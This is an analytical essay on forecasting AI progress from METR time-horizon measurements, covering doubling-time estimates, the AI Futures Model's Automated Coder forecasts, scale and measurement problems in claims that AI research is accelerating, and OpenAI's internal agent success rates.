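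The period used to estimate the trend can matter just as much. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. At those rates, 2.63 doublings would take 12 to 18 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November doubling time doesn't show whether that slowdown has begun, because it is longer than the 89 days METR had measured for models since 2024 but shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023, and it comes from different tasks.

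A level error also makes forecasts hard to score. Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend in case growth had sped up. The 27 hours reported in November is close to that, but the forecast was for METR's older tasks, and when METR last changed its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. A shift of that size in either direction would turn 27 hours into 17 or 42, which is nearly the whole range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles.

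### When the relation bends

If a relation bends beyond the tested tasks, no single pair of k and c can describe it. A horizon doubles when ability rises by the same amount that difficulty rises when human time doubles. On METR's older tasks, this amount was about 0.6 log-odds. If the same holds for the new ones, a doubling time of 3.6 months means ability rises by about 0.17 log-odds a month.

Suppose ability keeps rising at that rate, but beyond 27 hours each doubling of task length adds 1.2 to difficulty instead of 0.6. The doubling time then becomes 7.2 months, and the work month is 19 months away. If each doubling adds only 0.3, it is less than five months away. Results on tasks of up to 27 hours can't distinguish these cases. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the relation between length and difficulty does change.

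Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. This would happen even if ability grew steadily, as long as each doubling of task length added less difficulty than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches one work month after 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 under steady doubling. It reaches one work year after 17 months, compared with 22. After 36 months it is infinite, whereas steady doubling would bring it to about 14 work years. Forecasters who agree about the next year can therefore make very different forecasts for 2029.

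### How AI 2027 and its successors use horizons

*AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence within a year. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), a critique of METR's horizon measure, that measure was the main input to the scenario's timelines.

The same forecasters, now at the AI Futures Project, later built the AI Futures Model. It predicts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, the forecasters use horizons. They need the current doubling time of horizons, the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would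 have, and a view on whether horizons are growing faster than exponentially.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised two of these inputs in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

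If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the forecast date forward by about six months. A 2.3-fold error in all of METR's human times would move the date by less than five months. So a change in one forecaster's impression of what a job demands can shift the forecast more than a large error in timing the tasks.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using horizons this way. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The inputs depend on quite different assumptions:

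| Input | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Current doubling time | Errors in human times don't vary with task length |
| Current horizon | Human times are right on average |
| Growth beyond the tested tasks | Human time keeps predicting difficulty for AI in a known way |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Success on long tasks reflects the abilities the job needs, in AI as in people |
| Coding uplift | Engineers' speed with and without AI is known |
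| Revenue | Revenue keeps a stable relation to coding ability |

Measurement invariance matters most for the required horizon. An engineer who can finish a year-long project can usually also plan, remember earlier decisions and notice when a goal has changed, so success on such projects is good evidence that the engineer can do the job. But an AI system with the same success rate may have a different mix of abilities.

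Coding uplift avoids this problem because it compares engineers' speed with AI to their own speed without it. The forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, which is the speed that AI adds. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, three doublings of the extra 0.5 would make them 5 times as fast. The extrapolation still requires a good estimate of the uplift, and engineers may misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

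By November the forecast no longer depended mainly on the horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group changed its forecast because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

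### Whether acceleration depends on the scale

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the measured pace as 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusion as about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

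To say that progress has doubled in speed, one has to compare the size of a recent gain with the size of an earlier one. This requires a scale with equal intervals, as on a thermometer. There is a good case that benchmark scales are only *ordinal*, meaning that they rank models but don't fix the distances between them. Consider three invented models, released a year apart:

| | Share of items right | Log-odds | Odds |
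|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Second model | 82% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Third model | 93% | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Progress appears to be | slowing | steady | accelerating |

All three columns describe the same results. Item response models use log-odds, which makes sense for predicting answers, but equal steps in the log-odds of answering chemistry questions need not be equal steps in knowledge of chemistry. Hours have the same problem. Each doubling of a horizon adds more hours than all earlier progress combined, but few people would call going from 12 to 24 hours a greater advance than all the progress from the first computer to 12 hours.

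The choice of benchmarks can also distort an index. If newer benchmarks mostly test reasoning, and newer models have improved mostly at reasoning, the index will rise faster even if progress across a wider range of tasks has not sped up.

Claims about dates don't have this weakness. If a scenario predicted a certain score after six months and models took nine, they progressed at 67% of the predicted pace, on any scale that ranks the scores the same way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. To the extent that such figures come from dates, the objection that scores only give a ranking doesn't apply to them. It does apply to claims that a single rising series is accelerating, because the series never covers the same stretch of the scale twice.

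The usual reply is that several measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and tested how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

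This makes it less likely that the acceleration comes from a quirk of one test. But the three measures that sped up are not independent. They all lean towards programming and maths and use a logistic formula to turn successes into a scale. Epoch AI's main version of the data also includes only models that outscored every earlier one, so the two lines never cover the same range of scores. A scale that stretches at the top could produce the steeper line.

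WeirdML shows that the logistic formula doesn't always create acceleration. Its results may differ because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The most defensible reading is that progress sped up on programming and maths tasks that software can check, though the size of the speedup depends partly on the scale.

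Forecasts depend heavily on that amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the pace of progress has doubled. Faster researchers speed up only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and computing power matter equally, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Cotra estimates that researchers are working 4 to 9 times as fast, or about 10 times after accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find.

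The factors of 2.5 to 3 assume that algorithms account for between half and two thirds of normal growth in effective compute. With the same shares, an overall pace of exactly 2 times normal would require researchers to work 6 to 9 times as fast. If the true pace were 1.5 instead, algorithms would need to improve only 1.75 to 2 times as fast, and researchers to work 3 to 4 times as fast. Correcting for a modest distortion of the capability scale can therefore halve the estimated speed-up of researchers.

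Anthropic's safety policy also depends on the scale, because it defines "dramatically accelerated" progress partly as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed that threshold. There may be better evidence for this than the index, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even with full access, METR's researchers found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

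### Horizons on the companies' own work

Companies can also record how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) introduced this kind of measurement in September. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. People had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours.

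In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the results with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Placing the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's formula to these rates gives a rough horizon. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, so progress can look fast or slow depending on the success rate used. But the 80% figures lie far outside the two groups' range of 2.8 to 5.7 hours.

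The commentator Naam calculated larger gaps at 80% success, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, by matching each company's models to horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models available on 1 September had a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

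The ratio of 133 overstates the conflict with METR's measurements. It uses an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while METR's 27 hours was measured at 50% success. The 50% horizon is typically five times the 80% horizon, so METR's result corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That difference is still large, but it could have several causes besides weaker performance on real work.

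One possible explanation is that the estimates describe different people's time. METR times skilled outsiders, and on a few problems in METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own researchers, 2.2 hours of their time could correspond to 11 to 40 hours for an outsider, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

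Impossible tasks would also lower internal horizons, especially the 80% horizon. METR can remove faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do. If 15% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With METR's average slope of 0.6, this would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter, so the 50% figures are safer to compare.

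Researchers also choose what to delegate. As agents improve, people may hand them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. People may also learn which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate progress. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned its figures don't isolate changes in capability. The internal figures cover whichever models the company's staff were using, while METR's 27 hours is for the best public models. If Anthropic's models were well ahead, some of the gap would reflect a difference between companies.

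The remaining explanation is that agents really are worse at ordinary research work than at benchmark tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This weakness probably explains some of the gap, since models also did worse on METR's judgment tasks than on its coding tasks. A company could estimate how much by having outside professionals attempt a random sample of its delegated tasks, recording how long each task takes and discarding the impossible ones.

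The internal success rates are useful without adjustment for forecasts about OpenAI's own research. The log-odds of success on 4-to-8-hour tasks rose by about 1.3 in seven months. At that rate, success would reach 80% around September 2027, if the mix of tasks stays the same and enough of them are possible. This forecast doesn't require a common scale for people and AI, because the estimated hours only sort tasks into groups. A uniform error in those estimates would change the groups' labels but not the trend.

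### From a long horizon to automated work

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* attributes two time-horizon thresholds to METR: tens of hours for substantially automating AI research, and a month for causing a catastrophe. Public models have now reached horizons of tens of hours on tasks with checkable answers, so the claim about research can be compared with what has happened.

The evidence that AI research has been substantially automated is mixed. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself.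 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found that AI had automated some components of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Whether this counts as substantial automation depends on how "substantial" is defined, which is a problem for a threshold meant to give advance warning.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether such thresholds can work at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. The paper also points out that a benchmark needs tasks whose solutions somebody already knows how to recognise, while many important problems are hard precisely because nobody knows what a solution would look like.

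In the discussion below the critique, one reader replied that the horizon trend is an empirical regularity, like the laws relating a model's size to its prediction error, and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Another argued that a good measure for AI doesn't need to explain differences between people, because people and AI may have different limits. Both replies reasonably defend the trend but offer less support for the thresholds, because a regular rise in performance on coding tasks doesn't show how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do a researcher's job.

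A forecast of faster AI research may not need such a threshold. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that, for now, research will speed up mainly through people and AI working together, each doing what they do best. A researcher whose agent fails half of its four-hour tasks can still gain a lot if failures are easy to spot. Google's finding shows that such gains don't automatically speed up the whole process, since the steps AI can't do may hold back the rest.

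Surveys offer a more direct way to track the Automated Coder milestone, because it is defined by what a company would give up to keep its AI. OpenAI asked 101 people a smaller, hypothetical version of that question. According to The Rundown AI, the median answer was that three months with frontier agents would be worth giving up 40% of the team. The milestone corresponds to an answer of 100% from a company's leaders about all its software engineers. The survey doesn't measure that, and people may answer differently when real colleagues would lose their jobs. But repeating it every few months would track progress towards the milestone without anyone having to decide how many hours of human work an Automated Coder should be able to handle.
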